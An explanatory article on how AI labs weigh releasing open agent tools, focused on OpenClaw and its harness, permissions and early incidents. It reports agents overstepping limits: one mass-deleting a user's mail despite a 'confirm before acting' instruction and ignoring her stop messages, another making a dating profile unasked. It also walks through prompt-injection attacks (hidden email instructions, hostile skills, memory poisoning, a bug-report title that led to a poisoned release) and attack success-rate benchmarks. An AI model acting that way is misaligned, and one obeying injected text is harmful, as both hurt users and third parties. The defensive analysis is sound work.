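# How frontier AI labs decide whether to release powerful open agent tools

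## What an open agent tool is, and what a lab has to decide

An agent tool is software that lets a language model take actions on a computer or online for a user. A language model on its own only produces text. It can suggest replies to emails, for example, but the user has to paste them into the mail program. An agent tool connects the model to the mail program so that it can send the replies itself. Agent tools often also connect the model to files, calendars, a web browser and the command line.

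Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By April 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered agent tools for programmers. In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer working alone, published the program that became OpenClaw, the tool that made agents famous outside programming. He let anyone read, run and change its code. According to Fortune (2026), once a user had linked it to a chatbot, it could manage calendars, browse the web, shop, read files, write emails and send messages through apps like WhatsApp. In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI, which also backs the non-profit foundation that now looks after the project.

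A lab had the models, engineers and money to publish such a tool first, but did not do so. It then supported one that an individual had already published. Whether those two decisions are consistent depends a good deal on what a lab would be releasing.

### How a request becomes an action

Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, describes an agent as "a model plus instructions and tools, wrapped in a runtime" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Developers usually call everything around the model the harness. This program gives the model its tools, memory and permissions, and a loop in which to act.

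Suppose a user sends OpenClaw the WhatsApp message "answer my unread email", and three emails are waiting. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, part of the project's documentation, divides a run into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. In practice the request would go roughly like this:

1. The message reaches the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's own machine. As United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains, it sits between the messaging apps, the tools and the model. The Gateway matches the message to a conversation and queues it, since two runs on one conversation could interfere with each other.
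2. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: OpenClaw's standing instructions, notes on how to do particular tasks, the conversation so far and the new request. Memory comes in here too. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness stores notes in plain text files on the user's disk and loads them again when needed.
3. The harness sends this text to the model, typically over the internet to a lab's servers. The model returns more text, in this case a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search for unread mail.
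4. The harness checks that the inputs have the right form and that the permissions allow the call, and then runs the tool. The three emails come back.
5. The harness adds the emails to the context and calls the model again. This time the model returns a tool call that sends a reply to the first email. The cycle continues through the second and third. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent tool for programmers.
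6. Eventually the model returns an ordinary answer with no tool call in it. The harness passes that answer to WhatsApp, saves a record of the run and stops.

Every action the model takes on the mailbox goes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to put limits. Step 5 also puts strangers' words in the same stream of text as the user's request. This allows prompt injection, an attack in which the model treats text the agent reads, such as an email, as an instruction.

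Permissions come in two kinds. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its agent for programmers, distinguishes the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's actions can reach, from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask the user. By default, Codex has no network access, and on a user's own machine its sandbox typically confines it to the current project folder. OpenClaw's defaults are much looser. According to ClawDocs' *Core concepts*, a community guide, OpenClaw runs commands without approval prompts or a sandbox unless the user changes the settings, and its tools have the same permissions as the user. If the replies in the example go out through a command-line mail program, the user can't review them first by default.

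In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Steinberger describes these defaults as a hard balance between convenience for users and enough safety. GitHub adds that users complained about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace.

A run can also start without a message. United Nations University notes that OpenClaw goes through a checklist every 30 minutes, so it can start work while its owner is asleep. The default time limit for a single attempt by a model is 48 hours.

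### Three meanings of "open"

People use "open" for at least three different properties of an agent tool, and a tool can have one without the others.

An open agent tool is one whose harness code anyone may read, run and change. OpenClaw, for example, is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the code as long as the licence notice stays with it.

The model's weights can be open. Weights are the numbers set during training that determine what the model outputs. Anyone with the weights and strong enough hardware can run the model without involving its maker.

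Finally, access can be open, meaning that anyone who signs up can use the product. Claude Code is open only in this sense, since the public can subscribe to it but Anthropic does not publish its source code or the weights of the models behind it.

OpenClaw often combines an open harness with a closed model. The installation steps in freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* include getting a key to Anthropic's API, the paid service through which outside programs call Anthropic's models. Someone who follows the guide can rewrite every line of the harness, but step 3 of the loop still runs on Anthropic's computers and under Anthropic's terms. The same harness can also run with an open model. NVIDIA, the chip maker, offers a bundle that installs OpenClaw and NVIDIA's own open Nemotron models on the user's hardware, according to OpenClaw's post launching its foundation.

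OpenAI had combined an open harness with closed models before Steinberger did. In April 2025, it released the harness of its Codex command-line tool under the permissive Apache 2 licence, with its own models behind it, as Willison (2025) noted at the time in *openai/codex*. By the definition above, Codex was an open agent tool seven months before OpenClaw existed, so labs as well as individuals have published such tools. But Codex was built for programming and came with a sandbox and user approvals. Labs had not published an always-on assistant with free access to a person's accounts and machine. Codex and OpenClaw therefore differ more in reach and default permissions than in whether their code is open.

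### Code that stays out, and a model that can be withdrawn

Releasing a harness differs from releasing a model, as an accident at Anthropic shows. At the end of March 2026, the company mistakenly exposed Claude Code's source code, around 500,000 lines (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic promptly removed the package, but *Inside Claude Code* counted more than 40,000 forks, or separate copies, by then. The company used copyright claims to remove more than 8,000 copies and derivatives from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Newser's *Anthropic Accidently Leaks Code Behind Its Hit Tool*. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) reported that the code was still available online in various forms.

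Anthropic had the legal right to demand those copies back but could not recover them all. A lab that publishes a harness under the MIT licence gives up that right. The leak did not include the weights of Anthropic's models, though, and a copied harness does nothing until someone connects it to a model. If the weights had leaked too, people could have used the copies without needing anything more from Anthropic.

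A closed model therefore gives its maker some control over how a harness is used even after the harness code is out, and Anthropic has used that control, at least partly. From 4 April 2026 it stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate Claude plans with OpenClaw and required separate payment, which The Next Web (2026) said could raise some users' costs up to fiftyfold. In May Anthropic announced that its paid plans would cover outside harnesses again, through a separate monthly credit, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported. By 15 June it had paused this plan, and Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that third-party apps still drew on customers' ordinary subscription limits.

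The episode was about the cost of computing, since agents use far more of it than people typing into a chat window. It is decent evidence that a supplier can change the terms for an open harness overnight, but weaker evidence that a supplier could shut down a dangerous one. OpenClaw works with models from any lab, so a user whom Anthropic cuts off can switch to OpenAI's or Google's, and a user with open weights doesn't depend on a supplier. How useful it is for a lab to be able to cut off access probably depends mainly on how much worse the next available model is.

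### Where OpenClaw came from

Steinberger had wanted a personal assistant of this kind since April 2025. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview from February 2026, he recalls loading his WhatsApp history into one of OpenAI's models and asking it questions about his friendships. The results impressed him, but he moved on to other projects because he assumed all the labs would work on it. By November he had not seen the product he expected, and he told Fridman he "was annoyed that it didn't exist."

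He built the first prototype in an hour. It passed each incoming WhatsApp message to Claude Code and sent the answer back, so at that stage it used a lab's harness as well as its model. Adding support for images took a few more hours. On a trip to Marrakesh, he sent the agent a voice message without thinking. He had never built it to handle voice messages, but it replied. The file had arrived without an extension, so the agent inspected the header to identify the audio format, then converted the file. It found no transcription program on the machine, but it did find a key to OpenAI's service, which it used to have OpenAI transcribe the recording.

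Steinberger describes this as the moment the idea clicked for him, and it also matters to anyone deciding on a release. He had written no code for any of those steps. Once a harness gives a model the command line, what the tool can do depends mostly on the model and on what is on the machine, including credentials nobody meant it to use. A reviewer could read the whole harness and find no code for transcribing voice messages. The harness is also likely to become more capable each time someone plugs in a better model.

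The code went public on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, according to the project history that Willison (2026) extracted. It was described then as a WhatsApp relay, and by 19 December as a "Personal AI Assistant". Around the New Year, Steinberger put his own agent into a public Discord chat room so that people could see it work. He had not yet built a sandbox, and the only protection was an instruction telling the model to listen to no one but him. Strangers tried to hack it while he kept programming in front of them. He says the project's growth began then.

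*Agents Unleashed* dates the large jump to late January 2026, after a post on the technology site Hacker News. On 30 January, Steinberger reported 2 million visitors in a single week and more than 100,000 GitHub stars, in an announcement reproduced in Tsai's *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026). AFP's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026) reported that the project had passed 150,000 stars by 2 February. Willison (2026) reported 196,000 stars on 15 February, and GitHub listed about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks on 26 August.

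Stars are bookmarks, and many people bookmark software they never install. In the foundation's mid-2026 launch post, OpenClaw claimed 4.5 million new "claws" a week, a figure closer to actual use. The post does not define a claw, and one person can run several, so this is not a count of users either. Adoption was clearly very large and fast, but none of these figures measures how many people rely on the tool.

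Steinberger's remark about the labs shows that the idea was obvious to at least one experienced developer months before he built it. The prototype took an hour, so it is hard to believe that engineering difficulty stopped anyone. Neither fact shows whether any lab considered such a tool and turned it down, or was busy with other things.

### The lab's options

A lab that could build a tool like OpenClaw has five broad options.

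- It can decide not to build one.
- It can build one and keep it internal. The code that leaked from Claude Code contained potential future features, which *Inside Claude Code* names as Kairos and autoDream, so a lab may have more working in-house than its public products suggest.
- It can release in part, by limiting who gets the tool, what the tool can reach or how much of the code is public. In early 2026 Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general computer work, could use only folders that the user had chosen, while OpenClaw could reach the whole computer, as The Information pointed out.
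- It can release in full, with open harness code, broad permissions and no restriction on who may use it. The lab can do this and still keep the model closed. Publishing the weights as well would be a further and much larger step.
- It can support someone else's project with money, staff, code or computing. OpenAI does this for OpenClaw, and so does Microsoft, which contributes code and has built a product of its own on top of it.

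The options differ in how easily a lab can reverse them. A lab can still release a tool it has kept internal, or widen access to one it has partly released. After a full release, the lab can stop maintaining the code or refuse to serve its own model to people who run it, but the code stays in circulation. Waiting therefore has some value whenever a lab expects to learn more about the risks, though it also has a drawback if someone else publishes in the meantime. Supporting an outside project is different because the code is already public. The lab can withdraw its money and staff, but the tool will continue in some form without them.

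A lab that doesn't build an open agent tool may still have to make decisions about tools that others build. Anthropic did not publish OpenClaw, but its Claude models had become what The Next Web called the "engine of choice" for people running open-source agents, so it had to decide whether those people could use its models, at what price and under which conditions.

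## What can go wrong when an agent has broad access

An agent that can answer a person's email can also send the wrong reply, delete the mailbox or forward messages to a stranger. Only some of these failures require an attacker. Prompt injection is probably the hardest to rule out, because it comes from the way language models process text.

### Data and instructions in one channel

Most software keeps instructions apart from data. When a shop's website looks up a customer's name, a well-written program sends the database the query and the name separately. If a customer types a database command into the name field, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their name. Programmers adopted this practice after years of break-ins that worked because programs sent the query and the name as one piece of text.

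Language models don't yet have an equivalent of the separate channel that databases use to keep data apart from commands. A model receives emails in the same text as the user's request and infers from the wording which parts to act on. Developers can label the emails as untrusted and train the model to disregard commands inside them. This makes the model less likely to obey a stranger, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a separate channel does.

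Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its report on how it tested the model, describes a typical attack. An attacker sends an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text too and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

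In August 2025 the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (reposted by Willison, 2025). OpenAI conceded that December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The newest models resist these attacks far better than the models of 2025 did, but they rely on training and filters, which make successful attacks unlikely but can't rule them out.

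### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Simon Willison, co-creator of the Django web framework, proposed a test for whether an attacker can use an agent to steal data. The test is whether the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside, a combination Willison called the "lethal trifecta" (Krebs on Security, 2026).

The theft fails if any of the three is missing. If the agent never reads strangers' text, an attacker has no way to manipulate it. If it has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If it can't send anything out, an attacker may still fool it but can't get the data.

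Giving a personal assistant access to a mailbox is enough to meet all three of Willison's conditions, because a mailbox holds private messages, receives mail from strangers, and can send mail. The user in the earlier example, who asks OpenClaw to answer three unread emails, has met them before adding a browser or a calendar. A developer can't remove any of the three conditions without removing much of what people want the tool for.

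Willison's test covers only data theft, so an agent that passes it may still be dangerous. If the agent can delete files or move money, an attacker who gets it to read malicious text can do damage without sending any data out.

Persistent memory makes all of this worse. If an injected instruction gets into the notes that OpenClaw saves for later runs, it remains there after the user deletes the email that carried it, and the agent can act on it days later in a run that contains nothing else suspicious. Separating the three conditions into different runs therefore doesn't help much if the runs share a memory. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies in which researchers stress-tested agents, included injection through memory and outside files among its methods. Case studies of this kind can show that a weakness exists, but not how often an attacker could exploit it.

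### OpenClaw's first months

When Steinberger announced his move to OpenAI on 14 February 2026, OpenClaw had been public for less than three months, and people had already run into most of the ways a tool like this can fail.

One of the simplest failures, which had little to do with AI, was that some owners left the web page they used to manage OpenClaw open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester who founded the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of such servers in a cursory search in early 2026, Krebs on Security reported. If the settings were wrong, an outsider could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages from every connected app. They could also message the owner's contacts in the owner's name and change what the owner saw.

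Add-on skills were another problem. A skill is a folder of instructions that tell the agent how to do a task, and users can download skills from a public repository called ClawHub. In late January 2026, Cisco's AI security team tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data out and injected instructions without the user noticing. O'Reilly ran an experiment on ClawHub to show how easily an attacker could spread a hostile skill. A bad skill is worse than a bad phone app in one respect. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) points out that the model chooses when to use each skill and how to combine it with others, so a small mistake in permissions can spread further than the user expects.

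Goldman's article also quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on the danger that people give OpenClaw more authority than they realise. Steinberger's own agent had given a harmless example of this in Marrakesh, when it found and used an OpenAI key he had never told it about.

An attack began on 28 January 2026 with Cline, an AI tool for programmers. Cline's maintainers had set up a Claude agent to sort incoming bug reports, and any GitHub user could start it by filing one. An attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package, then exploited several more weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. According to Krebs on Security, the update put OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines whose owners had never agreed to it. The attacker chose to install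 OpenClaw, but the security hole was in Cline's setup, not OpenClaw's code. An agent whose job was to read bug reports had enough authority to start a chain of events that ended in an official release.

Agents also did things no one had asked for. The Taipei Times reported on 14 February 2026 that Jack Luo, a computer science student, had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and join sites built for agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating platform, and was screening possible matches. Luo said the profile didn't reflect him authentically. No attacker was involved, and the agent arguably didn't malfunction, since "explore" is a very broad instruction.

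The best-known mistake came in late February, about a week or two after the announcement, when Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched OpenClaw start mass-deleting her email. She had told it to "confirm before acting". She messaged it to stop but couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. Her instruction to confirm was only text in the model's input, and presumably nothing in the harness enforced it. A harness that blocks delete commands until the user clicks a button would require confirmation even if the model ignored the instruction.

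It's hard to say how common these problems were, because the cases come mostly from security professionals who went looking for them and from users who posted about their own. Nobody counted the people who used OpenClaw without trouble.

### How often attacks succeed

Controlled tests have measured how often agents fail, at least under prompt injection. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 120 test cases based on five kinds of professional work: software engineering, finance, healthcare administration, law, and running computer infrastructure. Each case hides hostile text in exactly one place that the agent encounters while working, which may be a skill file, an email or a web page. The conversations run to 64 turns, so the agent has plenty of context before it encounters the attack. The researchers ran each case three times, used the majority result, and collected 2,520 trials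 in isolated environments.

These are the shares of attacks that succeeded when the models ran inside OpenClaw:

| Model | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |

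All five models followed hostile text more often when it appeared in a more official-looking location. This matters for memory too, because an agent's own notes are among the files it has most reason to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action in any of the tests. So a model can apparently learn to refuse some harmful actions consistently even while it still follows other hostile instructions.

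Wei and colleagues also tried two other harnesses, Nanobot and NemoClaw. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the overall rate rose from 40.0% in OpenClaw to 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. In Nanobot, emails also became more effective than skill files. They conclude that safety depends on the whole setup, not just the model. That seems right, but the comparison covers only one model, and the gap between harnesses is much smaller than the gap between models.

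All five models are now out of date. The most detailed source on newer models is Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, though Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The card includes results from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan created with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. It tests models in 37 scenarios, using 1,804 attacks from public hacking competitions that were chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%.

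Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the other labs' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%. These comparisons come from a competitor, and the models didn't all run with the same protections, but the results still suggest that the choice of model matters a lot for anyone who plugs one into an open harness. In February 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers, so outsiders have had little to check the comparison against.

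A fixed list of attacks flatters a model once developers know the list. The July version of the story shows how fast a figure can move: The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's test as 2.0% after 15 attempts, and the 4.8% in the September card came after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to what it reports. (Anthropic also changed the safeguards it ran during the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.)

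Anthropic therefore also uses attackers that adapt. For the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan trains an attacking program called Shade on the same scenarios used in the tests. The browser test uses attacks that people first developed against an older Claude model. The probes in the table below are filters that check incoming text for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without probes | Success with safeguards |
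|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use by screen and mouse | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |

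The browser row adds a second filter to the probes, one that blocks dangerous tool calls on their way out.

The high coding figures arose because Fable 5.1 comes with a classifier that sends requests about hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against helping hackers therefore made the agent more vulnerable to attack, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

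Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. This is a fair point about a closed product, but it is weaker for an open harness because an attacker can install a copy, connect the same model and practise attacks, although the model's provider might notice.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that its resistance to injection improved for web pages and tools but got worse for text that users paste in themselves. Pasting a stranger's message into a chat is very ordinary, so this weakness may matter more in practice than it sounds.

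### Why a low rate still matters

If an attack succeeds once in 100 attempts, the probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. At a success rate of 0.1%, roughly Fable 5.1's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 10%, and it takes around 1,000 attempts to reach 63%.

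Real attempts aren't fully independent. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 79% by the eighth, but it reached only 78.6% by the 200th. Some situations were probably easy to exploit and others nearly immune, so repeating the attack helped much less than the formula implies. The formula is best read as an upper estimate for a persistent attacker with a single target.

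An attacker with many targets doesn't need to try any of them repeatedly. If a million agents each read the same hostile email once, and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of compromised agents is 1,000, whether or not the attempts are independent. The actual number could be far from 1,000 if the agents share a model and a harness, because nearly all of them may resist a given email or nearly all may obey it. For a lab with a very large number of users, I expect this total to matter more than the chance that repeated attempts compromise a single agent.

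### Who gets hurt

Users bear much of the direct damage, such as Yue's deleted mail, stolen credentials, and money sent to the wrong account. They at least chose to install the tool, even if many didn't understand what they were accepting.

Broad access can also harm people who never chose to use an agent. If an OpenClaw user's mailbox leaks, so do the messages other people sent to it. An attacker who takes over an agent can write to the owner's contacts as the owner. AFP found at least one MoltMatch profile that used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent. The programmers who got OpenClaw through Cline's update had chosen to install only Cline.

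The harms that could become very large are those in which one action reaches many machines. Cline's update did so through a shared supply chain, and a single email sent to many inboxes could do so if the agents reading it run on the same model. Attackers could also use agents as tools of their own. According to Krebs on Security, Amazon described in February 2026 how a Russian-speaking hacker of apparently modest skill used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. The hacker didn't need OpenClaw, so the case is evidence about what AI adds to hacking in general, but weak evidence about what an open harness adds.

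Models refuse many malicious requests. In Anthropic's tests, the model behind Fable 5.1, without its extra safeguards, refused 90.3% of them when working as a coding agent and 85.7% when operating a computer. Opus 5.5, also tested without its product safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than the other models in Anthropic's comparison. But an attacker with an open harness can keep rephrasing a refused request or switch to a model that refuses less.

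### What defences achieve, and what they cost

Isolation is the most dependable defence, because it works even when the model fails. James Wilson, technology editor of the security show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't be comfortable running these agents without a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict firewall rules. He thinks many people just start OpenClaw on their laptops. Even version 2.0, from August 2026, leaves the sandbox off by default. Isolation also makes an agent less useful, since it can't answer email without access to the mailbox. Shea-Blymyer told Goldman that more access makes these systems both more interesting and more dangerous, and called this their fundamental tension.

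Approval prompts preserve more of the agent's usefulness but require the user's attention. They would probably have saved Yue's inbox. But they work poorly for an assistant that starts work every half hour while its owner is asleep, and someone who has approved 50 harmless actions in a row may not read the next request closely.

Filters interrupt the user less. In the coding tests above, probes cut the attack success rate by roughly four-fifths, and in the browser test the full set of filters stopped every attack. However, Anthropic built these filters into its own products, so someone who runs the same Claude model through OpenClaw benefits from its training but not necessarily from the probes.

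It's less clear how much the filters disrupt ordinary work, because Anthropic's injection results don't count the ordinary tasks that the probes interrupt. There are some hints from its other classifiers. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 23% of Fable 5.1's runs fell back to an older model, including about half of the coding runs. These were test scenarios full of hostile text, so everyday work should trigger the classifiers less. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against misuse while it works on reducing false alarms, which presumably disrupts some legitimate use.

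Better training may be the least disruptive defence for users, since a model that resists bad instructions can keep its access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. That would help with both attacks and mistakes like the one in Yue's inbox. Small changes to the agent's surroundings can also help. When Wei et al. replaced colleagues' names with job titles, leaks of a planted secret fell from 100% to 47.5%, though working without names would be awkward for a personal assistant.

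The remaining option is to keep people away from the tool. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. One of its maintainers, who goes by Shadow, had warned in January that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't run a command line. A hobby project can reasonably post that warning and carry on, but a lab selling an assistant to the general public would be telling most of its customers not to use it.

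## Why a large lab may hold back what a lone developer releases

Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, told AFP in late March 2026 that it "couldn't have come from those big companies" and that they "would have worried too much about what could go wrong" (Dawn, *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*, 2026). OpenAI had hired him about six weeks earlier.

Steinberger has an interest in this explanation because it makes his project something only an outsider could have done. He also had no inside view of the labs in 2025, and he had earlier explained his success differently, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast in February that he won because his competitors "all take themselves too serious". *Developer calls Open Claw a "ghost sitting in front of the computer"* (Knees, 2026) reports that he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that month, again, that he had expected the labs to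 build such an assistant themselves. If the labs had obviously been too worried to build it, he would have had no reason to expect them to for half a year. So he reached this explanation after the fact, though it could still be right.

### What a lab stands to lose

If a large lab and a lone developer release the same code and it causes harm, the lab bears a larger share of the consequences through lawsuits, regulation or lost trust. There are several reasons for this, and each matters more because the lab's release reaches so many people on the first day.

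OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which completes tasks online for subscribers, in July 2025, when 680 million people used ChatGPT every week. About four million paying users tried the agent around its launch, according to The Information. OpenAI had tested an earlier agent, with its safeguards off, on 100 ordinary tasks and found five mistakes that were hard to reverse or possibly severe. If four million people each gave an agent with that error rate one task a week, it would make 200,000 such mistakes a week. OpenAI estimated that asking users for confirmation cut the risk by about 90%, which would still leave 20,000 a week. ChatGPT Agent was newer and probably made fewer mistakes, but even a much lower error rate would regularly anger customers.

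A lone developer usually starts with a handful of users and can fix the first problems while few people are affected. OpenClaw had about two months like this before large numbers of users arrived in late January. Steinberger told Fridman he would have liked slower growth.

Bad publicity also hurts a lab more than a lone developer. If a lab's agent empties someone's bank account, people become warier of the lab's other products, even unrelated ones. Steinberger had no other products to protect and no revenue to lose. OpenClaw was costing him between $10,000 and $20,000 a month, and he came close to deleting it during the dispute over its name. A scandal might still have hurt his standing among programmers.

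Regulators and courts probably also give a large lab reason to hold back. A lab is easy to find, employs people in many countries and depends on governments' goodwill for the rest of its business. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), which gives them another reason to avoid a scandal. This may affect what they release now, but it is a weaker explanation for what they did in early 2025.

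Business customers want agents that are secure but don't keep refusing to work. They won't connect an agent to company mail if it might leak the mail, and Olson (2026), in *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI*, warned that making agents secure enough for businesses could take longer than the market expected. But in September 2026 Anthropic was trying to loosen some of the safeguards on its newest models after customers complained about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Commercial pressure therefore doesn't always favour caution, even at Anthropic, which has the stronger reputation for it.

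Internal review delays a release, whatever the motive for the review. Before OpenAI released its first computer-using agent, its Legal, Security and Policy teams all gave feedback, and its own staff and then outside testers in twenty countries tested the agent by attacking it. Each group can find a reason to wait. Reviewers will probably hear about it if they approve a product that later fails, but they may never learn what was lost by delaying a good one. Steinberger was "his own legal and security team" (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*), so he could have an idea in the morning and publish it by the afternoon.

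People at a lab may also hold back a tool because they don't want to hurt anyone. This motive is hard to observe from outside because it usually leads to the same precautions as fear of bad press. The precautions would differ for victims who are unlikely to blame the lab, such as people whose messages leak from a friend's mailbox, because a company that cared only about its reputation would spend little on protecting them.

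### The judgment-proof problem

Economists have a standard model of why a party with little to lose takes too many risks, which Shavell (1986) set out in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay the damages a court orders. For example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because they lose everything they own either way.

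In the model, a party chooses how much care to take. Let *x* be the cost of that care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. If the law makes a party pay for every accident it causes, a risk-neutral party whose total assets *y* are less than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are very low, it takes none.

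Suppose a developer could spend $2,000 on a precaution that halves the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%.

| Expected cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| To society as a whole | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| To a developer with $30,000 who must pay for any accident | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| To the same developer, who must pay only if careless | $3,000 | $2,000 |

In the second row, the precaution is worth its cost to society but not to the developer. The third row applies a negligence rule, under which a developer who takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. The precaution now removes the developer's whole liability rather than half of it, so the developer takes it. Shavell therefore finds the problem less severe under negligence, although it returns if the developer's assets are low enough.

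Low assets also distort a developer's decisions about whether to take up the activity at all and whether to buy insurance. Negligence rules don't fix the first distortion, because a careful developer doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. A developer with $30,000 has less reason to insure fully against a $100,000 loss, because seven-tenths of the premium would go toward the $70,000 they would never have had to pay.

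This explanation fits a typical hobbyist with an open-source project quite well, but not Steinberger. Roytburg mentions a reported €100 million exit from Steinberger's software company in 2023. His share may have been much smaller, but he told Fridman he was financially comfortable, and he presumably had far more to lose than the developer in the table. If low assets were the main reason individuals release what labs won't, he would have been one of the more cautious developers.

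The related disappearing defendant problem explains his position better. Economists use the term for parties whom nobody ever takes to court, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish them from parties who can't pay. When an OpenClaw user's messages leak, the cause might be the harness, which had code from 600 contributors by mid-February, or it might be the model, a downloaded skill or the user's own settings. If a victim has only a one in ten chance of bringing a successful claim against the developer, even a very rich developer expects to pay only a tenth of the harm. A claim against a lab is more likely to succeed, because a lab is a single, visible company with money and often supplies the model, the harness and the account.

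A company can be judgment-proof too. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. A lab is in the same position for any disaster that would cost more than the lab is worth. The model therefore predicts that labs will be more careful than individuals about leaked mailboxes and mistaken purchases, but not necessarily careful enough about catastrophes.

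A government could require anyone releasing a risky product to hold a minimum level of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve decisions about risk but may also keep out people with few assets whose activity is worthwhile. The rules could block a lot of useful open-source software, because many of the people who write it would never buy insurance to give it away.

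### OpenAI's delayed agent

OpenAI faced a smaller version of this decision a year before OpenClaw. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer through screenshots, mouse movements and typing (The Stack). OpenAI had been among the first labs to work on agents but had no equivalent on the market.

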